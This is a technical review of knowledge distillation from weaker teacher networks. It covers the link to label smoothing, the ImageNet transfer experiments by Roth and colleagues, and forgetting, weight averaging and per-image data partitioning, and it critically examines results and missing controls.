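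$$L_{\text{smoothing}} = (1-\lambda)\,H(e,q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$$

3. At a temperature of 1, the mixed distillation loss has the same form, with the teacher's output $p$ in place of $u$.

4. The teacher is frozen, so its entropy is also constant. Distillation is therefore equivalent to training on the target $(1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\,p$.

Label smoothing is thus distillation from a "teacher" that assigns every class the same probability for every image, and distillation is label smoothing in which a trained network's output determines how the probability is spread. Yuan and colleagues add that a high temperature brings the teacher's output closer to the uniform distribution $u$. They argue that poor teachers help because their soft targets regularize the student, even if those targets contain little reliable information about which classes are similar.

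The algebra alone can't establish this, because it holds for every teacher, including a perfect one, whether or not the content of $p$ matters. The argument from temperature also has a gap. The loss divides the student's logits by the same temperature, and the two outputs match only if the student's logits equal the teacher's up to a constant. A target can therefore look almost uniform and still contain everything the teacher has learned.

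An experiment with an artificial teacher provides a better argument. Yuan and colleagues constructed a target that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other classes, then softened it at a temperature of 20 or more. At a temperature of 20, with 100 classes, the correct class gets about 1.6% and each of the others 1.0%. The only information this "virtual teacher" contains about the image is its true label. The table gives the gains on CIFAR-100 in percentage points.

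| Student | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Stronger trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| ResNet18 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The virtual teacher did about as well as a real one, so gains of this size don't require any information about similar classes. Yuan and colleagues concluded that regularization by soft targets is "equally or even more important" than such information. However, plain label smoothing gave MobileNetV2 less than half the gain it got from the one-epoch teacher, so the simplest form of this regularization doesn't explain the whole gain. Two methods can also produce equal gains for different reasons, so the virtual teacher result shows only that regularization could explain the improvement from a trained teacher.

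### What would show that knowledge moved

Higher accuracy after training with a weak teacher is therefore not by itself evidence that the student learned something the teacher knew. One test is to replace the teacher's outputs with uninformative smoothing and keep the rest of the training the same. If the gain vanishes, it depended on the content of the teacher's outputs. The smoothing needs to be tuned as carefully as the distillation, because the virtual teacher and plain label smoothing gave such different results.

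Another way is to check which images the student improves on. If the teacher's knowledge was transferred, the gains should be concentrated on the positive flips between the teacher and a label-trained student. This test needs a control too, because better regularization, or just a second training run, would also correct some of them. If there are 30 positive flips and a student trained with uninformative smoothing corrects 10, the distilled student would have to correct clearly more than 10 to show that it learned from the teacher.

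Yuan and colleagues report only overall accuracies, so we can't apply this second test to their results. (Roth and colleagues later measured by class how much of the teacher's complementary knowledge their students took up.)

### Later evidence for and against

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) ran the replacement test in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. Their teacher and students had the same design and starting parameters. One group of students learned from the labels and the teacher, a second from the labels and uniform targets, and a third from the labels alone. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, using the best of three teacher weights for each kind of target. The last two rows are sound-classification tasks.

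| Task | Labels alone | Real teacher | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SpeechCommands | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| UrbanSound8K | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

Uniform targets did at least as well as a real teacher every time, which strongly supports the regularization account for these tasks. The students did sometimes copy their teacher. In the third row, the share of images on which student and teacher disagreed fell from 19.6% to 13.6% at the highest teacher weight, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Agreement increased far more on images the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Part of this imbalance is expected, because students trained on labels already agree with many of the teacher's correct answers, which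 leaves less room for an increase. These teachers were about as accurate as their students, so the experiment doesn't test weak teachers directly.

*Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) reports that students can benefit from an untrained teacher, which has no knowledge of the task. After a student had learned to match a network with random parameters, a simple classifier trained on the student's features was more accurate than one trained on the teacher's features or on the raw images. A student can therefore surpass its teacher without learning any facts about the task from it.

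Other results are harder to explain if soft targets only regularize the student. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), distilled students outperformed a student trained with label smoothing. Teachers trained with label smoothing also produced worse students, even when the smoothing had made the teachers more accurate.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and most of its students on only part of it. A student trained on 10% of the images reached 35.4% accuracy from labels alone. Label smoothing added 0.4 points, and distillation added 25.5. Regularization can't plausibly explain a gain that large, and the teacher had a lot of knowledge to transfer because it had learned from ten times as many images. When the student trained on all the images, distillation added 2.1 points and label smoothing 0.5.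 This smaller difference is less conclusive because Lanzillotta and colleagues didn't test a virtual teacher, which beat label smoothing by a similar margin in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also used teachers smaller than their students, on a larger version of CIFAR-10. When the student was about 77 times larger than the teacher, training on labels began to work better than distillation once the student had about 70% as many images as the teacher. As in Furlanello and colleagues' experiments, a student that learned only from a poor teacher's outputs ended up worse than one that learned from labels.

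*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) compared the confidence of language models trained in different ways. Label smoothing made DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, much less confident on all four text tasks, while distillation from the larger BERT made it more confident than training on labels did. When DistilBERT taught BERT, BERT became less confident on three of the four tasks, but the drop was much smaller than with label smoothing. Students seem to take on their teacher's level of confidence, which uniform smoothing can't explain. The study is poor evidence that a weaker teacher helps, because BERT's accuracy changed by only −0.6 to +0.4 points, with one run per setting.

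Part of the dispute is about what counts as label smoothing. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) describes distillation as an "adaptive version of label smoothing", and *Rethinking Knowledge in Distillation* (2025) still treats it as a learned form of smoothing. Sultan points out, about a similar proposal, that smoothing adds new information about the task when a trained network adjusts it for each input. A teacher that regularizes its student in this way can therefore also transfer knowledge. The claim that no knowledge is transferred follows only if the smoothing is the same for every input or depends only on the label.

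The explanation was also meant for students trained from scratch. Roth and colleagues added label smoothing when distilling into students that had already been trained. The transfer delta was positive in 54% of cases, compared with a median slightly above 40% for distillation with true labels but no smoothing. With weaker teachers the delta remained consistently negative, and stronger teachers helped less than before. A fully trained network may gain little from further regularization, and a weak teacher's wrong answers can still overwrite what the network already does well.

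## Why ordinary distillation from a weaker teacher harms a trained student

A trained student can lose accuracy when it learns from a teacher, and it usually does when the teacher is weaker. In the largest test of this, Roth and colleagues tried all 400 pairings of 20 student models and 20 teacher models, all already trained on ImageNet. The students' accuracies ranged from 72.1% to 84.5%, and the teachers' from 71.6% to 86.6%. Each student trained for 20 epochs to match its teacher's soft targets, with no true labels in the loss. To save computing time, they used a tenth of ImageNet, 130 images per class.

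A transfer counted as a success if it raised the student's accuracy at all, and the success rate was 32.5%. Going by the listed accuracies, the teacher was the better model in 213 of the 400 pairs, so some students must have failed to improve even with a stronger teacher. The learning rate (the size of each training step) is unlikely to be the reason. In a preliminary search on 33 pairs, the average transfer delta was negative at all four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01. Adding a true-label term to the loss raised the median success rate to only slightly above 40%.

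Roth and colleagues then repeated plain distillation on the full ImageNet training set with eight students and four teachers. The table gives the transfer deltas in percentage points, with each teacher's accuracy in the heading.

| Student | Type | Accuracy | VOLO-D2 (85.19%) | SWSL-ResNeXt101 (84.29%) | ResMLP-36 (79.77%) | CoaT-lite-mini (79.09%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 84.57% | +0.41 | +0.23 | −1.10 | −1.57 |
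| XCiT-P16 | transformer | 82.89% | +1.40 | +0.95 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| ResNetV2 | convolutional | 82.80% | +0.11 | +0.34 | −0.23 | −0.56 |
| PiT-B | transformer | 82.44% | +1.42 | +1.16 | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Mixer-B16 | MLP | 82.30% | +0.22 | +0.32 | −0.64 | −1.07 |
| SeNet154 | convolutional | 81.23% | −0.07 | +0.38 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| ResMLP-24 | MLP | 80.76% | +0.43 | +0.58 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| PiT-XS | transformer | 78.19% | +0.43 | +0.54 | +0.14 | −0.71 |

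The teacher was weaker than the student in 15 of these 32 pairs, and the student got worse in 14 of them. The exception was ConvNeXt with the teacher SWSL-ResNeXt101, which was only 0.28 points less accurate than ConvNeXt. In the 17 pairs with a stronger teacher, the student improved in 15. ConvNeXt was the most accurate student, and so the furthest ahead of the two weak teachers. It lost an average of 0.51 points across its four teachers.

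### Copying right and wrong answers alike

The plain distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher on every input, including those the teacher gets wrong. If ConvNeXt had copied CoaT-lite-mini perfectly, its accuracy would have fallen by 5.48 points to 79.09%, and it lost 1.57 of those points in 20 epochs.

We can estimate the effect of partial copying from the flips. Suppose that the student adopts the teacher's answer on a share $a$ of the positive flips and a share $b$ of the negative flips, and that nothing else changes. The transfer delta is then

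$$\Delta = a\,\rho^{+} - b\,\rho^{-}$$

If the student copies positive and negative flips equally often, $a = b$ and the delta is $a$ times the accuracy gap, $\mathrm{acc}(\text{teacher}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{student})$. This is negative for every weaker teacher, and the loss grows with the gap. The student gains accuracy only if $a/b$ is greater than $\rho^{-}/\rho^{+}$. With 30 positive and 80 negative flips, the student must be more than about 2.7 times as likely to adopt a correct answer as a wrong one. For a teacher 20 points behind with 2% positive flips, the ratio must exceed 11.

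These figures come from validation images, but the student learns from training images, on which classifiers usually make fewer mistakes. The flip rates therefore probably overstate how often the student is given a wrong target.

### When the teacher outweighs the true label

A true-label term should help, because it pulls the student back towards the correct class where the teacher is wrong. Whether it pulls hard enough depends on the teacher weight $\lambda$. At a temperature of 1, as in the comparison with label smoothing, the mixed loss is equivalent to training on the single target $m = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)e$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $e$ is the true label. For a single input, the loss is lowest when the student's output $q$ equals $m$.

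Take an image whose correct class is class 1, and a teacher that wrongly prefers class 2, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Teacher weight | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | right |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.08 | wrong |
| 1 (no label) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | wrong |

At a weight of 0.8, a student that was right about this image would reduce its loss by becoming wrong. In general, a wrong class $w$ overtakes the correct class $y$ in the mix when

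$$\lambda > \frac{1}{1 + p_w - p_y}$$

which is about 0.77 in the example. Since $p_w - p_y$ can't exceed 1, the threshold is never below 0.5. At a teacher weight of 0.5 or less, then, the best output is right on every correctly labelled image, however bad the teacher is.

Roth and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 0.5 with the true-label term. If the formula applies to their loss, none of their mixed targets favoured a wrong class over a correct label, so wrong targets can't be the only reason that the typical student failed to improve with more than half of its teachers.

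Whether the formula applies depends partly on the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Roth and colleagues write the student's distribution first, which, read literally, means $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead of the usual $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. But they used PyTorch, whose KL function takes the student's output first and still computes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. SuperGradients, another training library, calls the function in this order, so their published formula may follow the order of the code. However, one of their results suggests the literal reading is correct. When they replaced the KL divergence with the cross-entropy between the two models' soft targets, the average transfer delta was 1.2 points lower over 60 pairs. With the usual direction, the two losses differ only by a constant, so at the same settings they should have trained the student identically. The published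 formula and results therefore leave the direction uncertain.

In the example, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters. With $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the best outputs are about (0.66, 0.29, 0.05) at a weight of 0.5 and (0.43, 0.49, 0.08) at 0.8, so the top answers are the same as with the other direction. But the guarantee for weights up to 0.5 no longer holds, because with two classes and a weight of 0.5, a teacher more than about 88% sure of the wrong class outweighs the label. If Roth and colleagues used this direction, very confident mistakes by the teacher could explain more of the failures.

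### Forgetting

Further training can also damage the student's correct answers even when the teacher's targets don't contradict them. A network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so a training step that changes its output for one image also changes its output for others. Suppose the teacher and student both recognise a terrier, but the teacher gives "fox" more of the remaining probability than the student does. To match the teacher, the student has to adjust parameters that it may also need for telling other animals apart. It can then start to misclassify those animals, even though the teacher was right about the terrier and perhaps about the other animals too.

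Ordinary distillation can harm a student even when the teacher is stronger. PiT-XS lost 0.71 points of accuracy when distilled from CoaT-lite-mini, a teacher 0.90 points more accurate. Copying that teacher indiscriminately should have raised the student's accuracy.

Roth and colleagues also distilled each of three students from three teachers in turn. Each student gained less in total than it did from its best single teacher: PiT-B gained 0.80 points rather than 1.39, XCiT-P16 gained 0.48 rather than 1.31, and Twins gained 0.01 rather than 0.63. The gains should have built up if the students had kept what they learned, but the totals were close to the average gain from a single teacher. This suggests that distilling from each new teacher overwrote much of what the student had learned from the previous one.

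Requiring closer agreement with the teacher seems to make forgetting worse. Roth and colleagues tried contrastive distillation, in which the student also learns to match the teacher's internal features. The student learned about as much from the teacher as with ordinary distillation but lost much more of its own knowledge. Loosening the requirement by limiting the loss to the ten most probable classes raised the transfer delta by an average of 0.20 points. This fits the idea that matching tiny probabilities for hundreds of irrelevant classes harms the student, but the result comes from only six pairs.

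None of these tests measures how much each cause contributes. To measure that, one would have to count how often the teacher was right on the images that the student used to get right and now gets wrong. Roth and colleagues report how much knowledge the students lost, but they don't divide the loss by whether the teacher was right.

Roth and colleagues also found that convolutional students lost existing knowledge more easily than transformers and MLPs (networks made of simple fully connected layers), while larger students took up new knowledge more readily. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which builds in a stronger assumption about how images are structured. Much of the evidence comes from comparing students that were similar in two of three respects: accuracy, size and network type.

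The full ImageNet results fit this finding only in part. ResNetV2 and XCiT-P16 started with nearly equal accuracies, and the convolutional ResNetV2 lost less accuracy with both weak teachers. It did worse overall because it gained much less from the strong teachers. ConvNeXt lost more than any other student, but it also had the largest accuracy gaps. Size may also matter, since XCiT-P16 has about seven times as many parameters as ResNetV2.

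### Language models

Three papers from 2026 describe similar harm in language models. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* studies a method in which the student writes an answer and training moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher gives for the same text. The paper tested whether the opening part of each answer was enough for this training, using the weaker R1-Distill-1.5B to teach the stronger JustRL-R1-1.5B. The student's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell towards the teacher's level. The training used no final answers, so the student did not need to see the teacher's wrong solutions to get worse. This result comes from one pair of models on one benchmark.

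*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a test in which students learned from a weaker teacher's text instead of its probabilities. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, were trained to imitate answers from a Qwen3 model half their size. Both got worse on almost all of the question-answering tasks, although the same data improved them when the training method used those answers only as the better answer in a comparison. The paper attributes the decline to the lower quality of the smaller model's answers. But both methods used the same training settings, and settings that suit comparisons may be too aggressive for imitation, which could explain part of the decline.

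*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the two models' distributions may be too different for direct distillation to work well. It also says that copying a weaker model limits the student to that model's level and damages the student's general ability. The paper makes these points to motivate a new method, so they are weaker evidence than the two experiments.

### Tuning the loss for each pair

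Distillation from a weak teacher can work when the settings suit the teacher and student. In *Practical Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Pre-Trained Models*, Alballa and Canini (2024) divided CIFAR-10 among ten networks of the same design in five different ways. For each division, they let every network teach every other, which gave 90 pairs. With a temperature of 1 and a teacher weight of 0.5, weak teachers often harmed their students, especially when the students trained on their own data. At this weight, the usual loss never favours a wrong class over a correct label, which is further evidence that wrong targets are not the only cause of the harm.

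Alballa and Canini then tried 5 teacher weights and 11 temperatures to find the best setting for each pair. With these settings, students gained even from weak teachers. In three of the five data divisions, weaker teachers worked best with a lower weight and a lower temperature. Students also forgot less with weak teachers than under the standard settings, although tuning increased forgetting in the two divisions that split the classes among the networks randomly and unevenly.

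Roth and colleagues saw the same pattern in their search. Students did better with a smaller teacher weight when the teacher was weaker, and a temperature of 0.1 limited the damage but also the gains from strong teachers. But Roth and colleagues wanted one setting that would work for any pair, without knowing which model was better. Alballa and Canini chose a setting for each pair, which favors distillation because the best of many runs will often show a gain by chance.

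The ten networks had also trained on different images, whereas the models in the ImageNet experiments had all trained on the same collection. In one of the divisions, 91% of each network's images came from a single class, so even an inaccurate teacher could have learned about classes that its student had hardly seen. Finally, the lowest teacher weight in the search was 0.1, not zero, so some of the gains from weak teachers may have come from further training on the true labels rather than from the teacher.

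### Averaging the weights

The first remedy that Roth and colleagues tried was to limit how far the student's parameters, also called weights, could move. They kept two copies of them. Training changes the fast copy, $\theta^{\text{fast}}$, in the ordinary way. Every $N$ steps, the slow copy, $\theta^{\text{slow}}$, moves a small part of the distance towards it:

$$\theta^{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta^{\text{slow}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta^{\text{fast}}$$

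The best results came from $\tau = 0.9999$ with an update every second step. Each update moves the slow copy 0.01% of the way toward the fast copy, so after 10,000 updates the student's original parameters still make up about 37% of the slow copy. Brief swings in the fast copy mostly average out, while changes that persist throughout training are gradually absorbed.

With this averaging and a true-label term, the median success rate rose from slightly above 40% to 80%. The improvement is more impressive because the averaged version used a teacher weight of 0.7, high enough for a confidently wrong teacher to outweigh the label. But a success can be a very small gain, and a student that barely changes is unlikely to lose much. Some of the successes may also have come from averaging and further training on the labels, which could be tested with a run without a teacher.

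Averaging holds back useful changes as much as harmful ones. If a strong teacher corrects the student on a group of related classes, the slow copy takes up that correction no faster than it takes up a weak teacher's mistakes. Roth and colleagues write that the benefit from stronger teachers "suffers notably". Raising $\tau$ protects the student more but lets it learn less, and the same setting applies to every image. They therefore turned from restricting the parameters to choosing the images on which the student learns from its teacher.

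## Distilling only where the weaker teacher is more reliable

The second remedy that Roth and colleagues tried is data partitioning, which decides for every training image whether the student should learn from the teacher or keep its own answer. It needs one extra network, a frozen copy of the student made before the transfer begins. Training then repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. The teacher, the frozen copy and the student each compute their probabilities for every image.
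2. For each image, the algorithm compares the probability that the teacher gives the true class with the probability that the copy gives it.
3. If the teacher's probability is higher, the teacher's soft targets become the student's target for that image. Otherwise, the copy's do.
4. The student's parameters move to bring its outputs closer to the chosen targets.

Let $z_t$, $z_c$ and $z_s$ be the logits of the teacher, the copy and the student. For image $i$ with true class $y_i$, let $m_i = 1$ if $\sigma_{y_i}(z_{t,i}) > \sigma_{y_i}(z_{c,i})$ and $m_i = 0$ otherwise. With the KL divergence in its usual direction, the loss over $n$ images is

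$$L = \frac{T^2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ m_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{t,i}/T) \,\|\, \sigma(z_{s,i}/T)\big) + (1-m_i)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{c,i}/T) \,\|\, \sigma(z_{s,i}/T)\big) \Big]$$

Roth and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and no true-label term, because adding one made the results worse in their search.

The student and the copy are identical at the start, so the second term is zero and the parameters change only through training on the images assigned to the teacher. Once the parameters change, the second term pulls the student back towards its original outputs on the remaining images. Unlike weight averaging, which slows every change equally, this term resists changes only on images where the student should stay as it is.

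The rule picks the model that gives the true class more probability. When exactly one model is right, the rule rarely picks the wrong one. A model that misclassifies an image gives the true class at most half of the probability, because another class has at least as much. The rule therefore always picks the correct model if that model gives the true class more than half. If both models are right, the choice only affects how confident the student becomes. If both are wrong, the chosen target still favours a wrong answer.

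### Choosing without labels

The label-free version compares each model's highest probability, whichever class it belongs to. In these examples, class 1 is the true class.

| Case | Copy's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | Labelled rule | Label-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | teacher | teacher |
| Only the teacher right, and sure | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | teacher | teacher |
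| Only the teacher right, but unsure | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | teacher | copy |
| Only the copy right, teacher sure | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | copy | teacher |

The two rules always agree when both models are right, because each model's top class is then the true class. When at least one model is wrong, the label-free rule works if the correct model is usually the more confident one.

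### Results on ImageNet

Across the 400 pairings on a tenth of ImageNet, the labelled version raised the success rate from 32.5% with plain distillation to 92.5%. Roth and colleagues also plotted the transfer delta against the gap in accuracy and found gains even from much weaker teachers. But each point averages only the best quarter of the results for gaps of that size, so the plot doesn't show what a typical weak teacher achieves.

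The 32 pairs on the full ImageNet training set give a fairer picture. The table shows their average published transfer deltas, in percentage points, separately for weaker and stronger teachers.

| Method | 15 pairs with a weaker teacher | 17 pairs with a stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | −0.55 | +0.47 |
| Partitioning with labels | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| Partitioning without labels | +0.26 | +0.59 |

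With labels, almost all of the benefit over plain distillation came from the weaker teachers. ConvNeXt, the most accurate student, gained 0.26 points from ResMLP-36, a teacher 4.80 points less accurate. It lost 1.10 points with plain distillation from the same teacher. PiT-B, which is 2.67 points more accurate than ResMLP-36, gained 0.31 points from it, compared with a loss of 0.24 under plain distillation. The only student that got worse was Mixer-B16, which lost 0.05 points with CoaT-lite-mini.

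A gain of 0.25 points means the student gets 125 more of the 50,000 validation images right. If the transfer changes whether the student is right on 2% of the images, the standard error of the transfer delta is about 0.06 points, so some of the smallest gains could be chance. But 14 of the 15 students with weaker teachers improved, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Partitioning without labels worked about as well as partitioning with them. For six of the eight students, the average gains differed by no more than 0.05 points. The other two did better without labels. XCiT-P16 gained 0.96 points instead of 0.65, and PiT-B gained 0.95 instead of 0.55. Both students did better without labels with each of the four teachers, so the difference is probably not chance. We would expect a rule with less information to do worse, and Roth and colleagues don't explain why it did better for these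 two students.

The method also worked outside the original setting. Roth and colleagues tested another 36 pairings on each of three smaller image collections (birds, cars and everyday objects) and found gains from weaker teachers, although they again averaged only the best quarter of each group. They also fine-tuned the teachers on infographics before the transfer. Plain distillation from these teachers substantially lowered the students' ImageNet accuracy, while partitioning raised it.

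### Whether the gains come from the teacher

The students improved mainly through a drop in positive flips, which fell for all eight students by 0.16 to 0.74 points, while negative flips never changed by more than 0.13. Since $\rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$ equals the teacher's accuracy minus the student's, and the teacher doesn't change, the transfer delta is the fall in positive flips minus the fall in negative flips. For XCiT-P16, positive flips fell by an average of 0.74 points and negative flips by 0.08, which matches its gain of 0.65 points up to rounding.

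The students therefore made almost all of their net gains on images their teachers got right. This is evidence that the students learned from their teachers, because if the improvement were unrelated to the teachers, we would expect some gains on images the teachers got wrong, too. However, the averages combine weaker and stronger teachers.

Roth and colleagues also ranked the classes by their share of positive flips and measured the student's improvement in each class relative to its number of flips. Transfer was close to certain in the top classes, which together account for the first 2% of the flips. The rate fell as they included classes with fewer flips. They concluded that choosing a teacher with the right expertise can guide what a student learns.

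However, chance could produce some of this pattern. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and a teacher with 1,000 positive flips has 20 in the top 2%, perhaps all in one or two classes. Some classes rank at the top because the student happened to make more mistakes there than usual. Almost any further training would correct some of those mistakes, so the top classes would improve most even if the teacher had no special expertise.

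A control without the teacher would show how much of the improvement is of this kind, but Roth and colleagues report none. Such a control could replace the teacher with a second training run of the student's own recipe, which would have many positive flips but no expertise that the recipe lacks. If this second run improved the student as much as a weaker model of another design does, the weaker model's particular knowledge would not be needed to explain the gain. Using the frozen copy for every target would not work as a control, because the student would start at the minimum of its loss and would not change, apart from side effects such as weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters).

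The control also matters because the true labels influence the student under the labelled rule, even though the loss has no label term. The rule always chooses a target that gives the true class at least as much probability as the frozen copy does. Adding the labels directly to the loss made the results worse, and the label-free version did as well as the labelled one, which suggests that label information isn't the main cause of the gains. Without a run with an uninformative teacher, though, we can't say how much of the 0.25-point average gain comes from what the weaker models know.

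### From useful targets to correct answers

To test how well the label-free rule separates the teacher's helpful predictions from its harmful ones, Roth and colleagues measured how many flips it assigns to the teacher, and found that it assigns 72% of positive flips and 9% of negative flips. If 30 of every 1,000 images are positive flips for a pair like ConvNeXt and ResMLP-36, the accuracy gap of 4.8 points implies 78 negative flips.

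| Per 1,000 images | Total | Sent to the teacher | Left with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive flips | 30 | about 22 (useful) | about 8 (missed corrections) |
| Negative flips | 78 | about 7 (harmful) | about 71 (protected) |

If the student adopted the chosen model's answer on every flip, it would classify about 15 more images per 1,000 correctly, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. ConvNeXt actually gained 0.22 points from ResMLP-36 with the label-free rule, or about 2 images per 1,000.

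At these rates, useful assignments outnumber harmful ones as long as negative flips are less than eight times as common as positive ones ($0.72/0.09 = 8$). With 2% positive flips, this holds for accuracy gaps below 14 points. For a teacher 20 points behind, the rule would make about 14 useful assignments and 20 harmful ones per 1,000 images. This assumes the rates stay the same for much weaker teachers, but the teachers in the measured pairs were at most 5.5 points behind.

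*Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2025) gives enough data to repeat the comparison without assuming a flip rate. The paper studies two image transformers, ViT-S (78.8% accuracy) and the smaller ViT-T (75.5%). Both were right on 70.9% of the validation images, exactly one was right on 12.5%, and both were wrong on 16.6%. ViT-T was therefore right where ViT-S was wrong on about 4.6% of the images. When ViT-S learned from ViT-T through labelled partitioning, its accuracy rose by 0.34 points, about a fourteenth of that 4.6%.

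There are several likely reasons why so little of the available knowledge reaches the student:

- The student learns from training images, but the test uses new ones. A corrected training image only helps if the student picks up something that also applies to other images. If the teacher got the image right by luck, there may be nothing of this kind to learn.
- Most images offer no new answer. ViT-S and ViT-T agree on the correct class for 70.9% of images, so the targets there can only change how confident the student is. On another 16.6%, both available targets favour a wrong class.
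- The frozen copy also protects mistakes. In the example above, it teaches the student to keep its wrong answer on 8 of the 30 positive flips. Its targets for similar images can also hold back a correction.
- The training is short and cautious. In the plots for transformer students, the share of existing knowledge lost fell from as much as 8% with plain distillation to about 2% with partitioning, but the largest share of knowledge gained also fell, from about 4% to 2.5%.

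Roth and colleagues mention only the trade-off between learning and retention, and their experiments don't separate these causes.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, instead treat an input as useful when it contains both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a difficult one, which only a stronger model can learn. The weak model labels such an input using the easy pattern, and the strong model can then associate the difficult pattern with that label. They call the share of these inputs the overlap density and use it to choose between data sources. If they are right, choosing the more reliable target for each image isn't enough, because a correct target can still teach the student very little.

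### Several teachers

Roth and colleagues also combined three teachers in three ways: SWSL-ResNeXt101, VOLO-D2 and ResMLP-36. In the sequential method, the student learns from one teacher at a time, and a frozen copy of the improved student is used in the next transfer. In the parallel method, the rule chooses among the frozen copy and all three teachers for each image. The third method distils three separate students and averages their parameters. The table gives the transfer deltas in percentage points.

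| Student | Best single teacher | In sequence | In parallel | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-P16 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Twins | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| PiT-B | 0.86 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Distilling from three teachers in sequence improved students 59% more on average than distilling from the best single teacher, but most of this comes from Twins, whose gain rose by 150% from a low base. XCiT-P16 gained only 0.04 points more. The sequence also took 60 epochs of training, compared with 20 for a single teacher, so longer training may explain some of the advantage. Each new teacher added less than the one before because the student forgot more as it moved away from its original parameters. Starting with the strongest teacher made the forgetting worse.

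Roth and colleagues attribute the weaker results in parallel to a lack of retention, because using three teachers at once leaves fewer images assigned to the frozen copy. They suggest that averaging did poorly because the three students' parameters don't combine well. However, averaging students trained with plain distillation gave gains of 0.89, 0.43 and 1.19 points, more than averaging the partitioned students in all three cases. For PiT-B, it also beat partitioned distillation in sequence. Two of the three teachers were stronger than every student, so these results provide little evidence about combining weak teachers.

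### Independent tests

Jain and colleagues repeated the labelled method on 11 pairs of ImageNet models as a baseline for a method in which both models learn. The two models in each pair took turns as student and teacher, and all 22 transfers improved the student. The 11 students with weaker teachers gained between 0.04 and 0.69 points, averaging 0.37. Students with stronger teachers gained 0.60 points on average.

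They also combined each pair into an ensemble by averaging the two models' probabilities. On average, the ensembles were 1.00 points more accurate than their stronger member. Partitioned distillation from the weaker model therefore gave the stronger one a little over a third of the ensemble's improvement, without having to run both models.

These results confirm that partitioning rarely harms a student, but a control is needed to tell why a student improves. DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, gained 0.69 points from CoaT-lite-mini, which is 2.5 points less accurate, and 0.58 from MAE, which is 2.1 points more accurate. It improved by at least half a point with all four of its teachers. Each teacher may have given it different useful information, or DINOv2 may just benefit from more training on ImageNet.

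Alballa and Canini found less benefit with ten networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-10. Partitioning did about as well as plain distillation for three of their five ways of dividing the data and worse for the other two. When they used the student's own training images for distillation, weak teachers often harmed the student even with partitioning.

Plain distillation had some advantages in this comparison. On the student's own images, it gave the true labels half of the total weight, while partitioning used the label-free rule. On separate public images, Alballa and Canini added a frozen copy of the original student as an extra teacher for plain distillation, so both methods protected what the student already knew. Their experiments show that partitioning isn't always the best way to protect that knowledge, especially when labels are available. But they don't contradict its large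 advantage over distillation with neither labels nor a frozen copy.

### Confident mistakes

Partitioning did worst when each network had trained mostly on one class. A teacher trained mostly on cats may give "cat" a high probability for a picture of a dog. If the student recognises the dog with less confidence, the label-free rule will replace its correct answer with the teacher's wrong one. Alballa and Canini attribute the poor results to such "misleading confidence". The models in the ImageNet experiments had all trained on the same balanced dataset, which probably made their confidence easier to compare.

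The label-free rule needs both models to be well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. If either model is poorly calibrated, the comparison can favour a model for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In the third example in the table of rules, the teacher's answer is correct, but the rule chooses the copy because the teacher's probability is 0.50 and the copy's is 0.65. Multiplying the teacher's logits by four would raise its probability to 0.71 without changing its answer, and the rule would then choose the teacher. Doing this for every image would assign the teacher more positive flips but also more negative ones.

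Confidence helped identify which model was right when comparing ResNet-50 with CLIP-S, but not when comparing two runs of the same training recipe. Label-free partitioning should therefore work best for models trained in different ways, provided neither is systematically overconfident.

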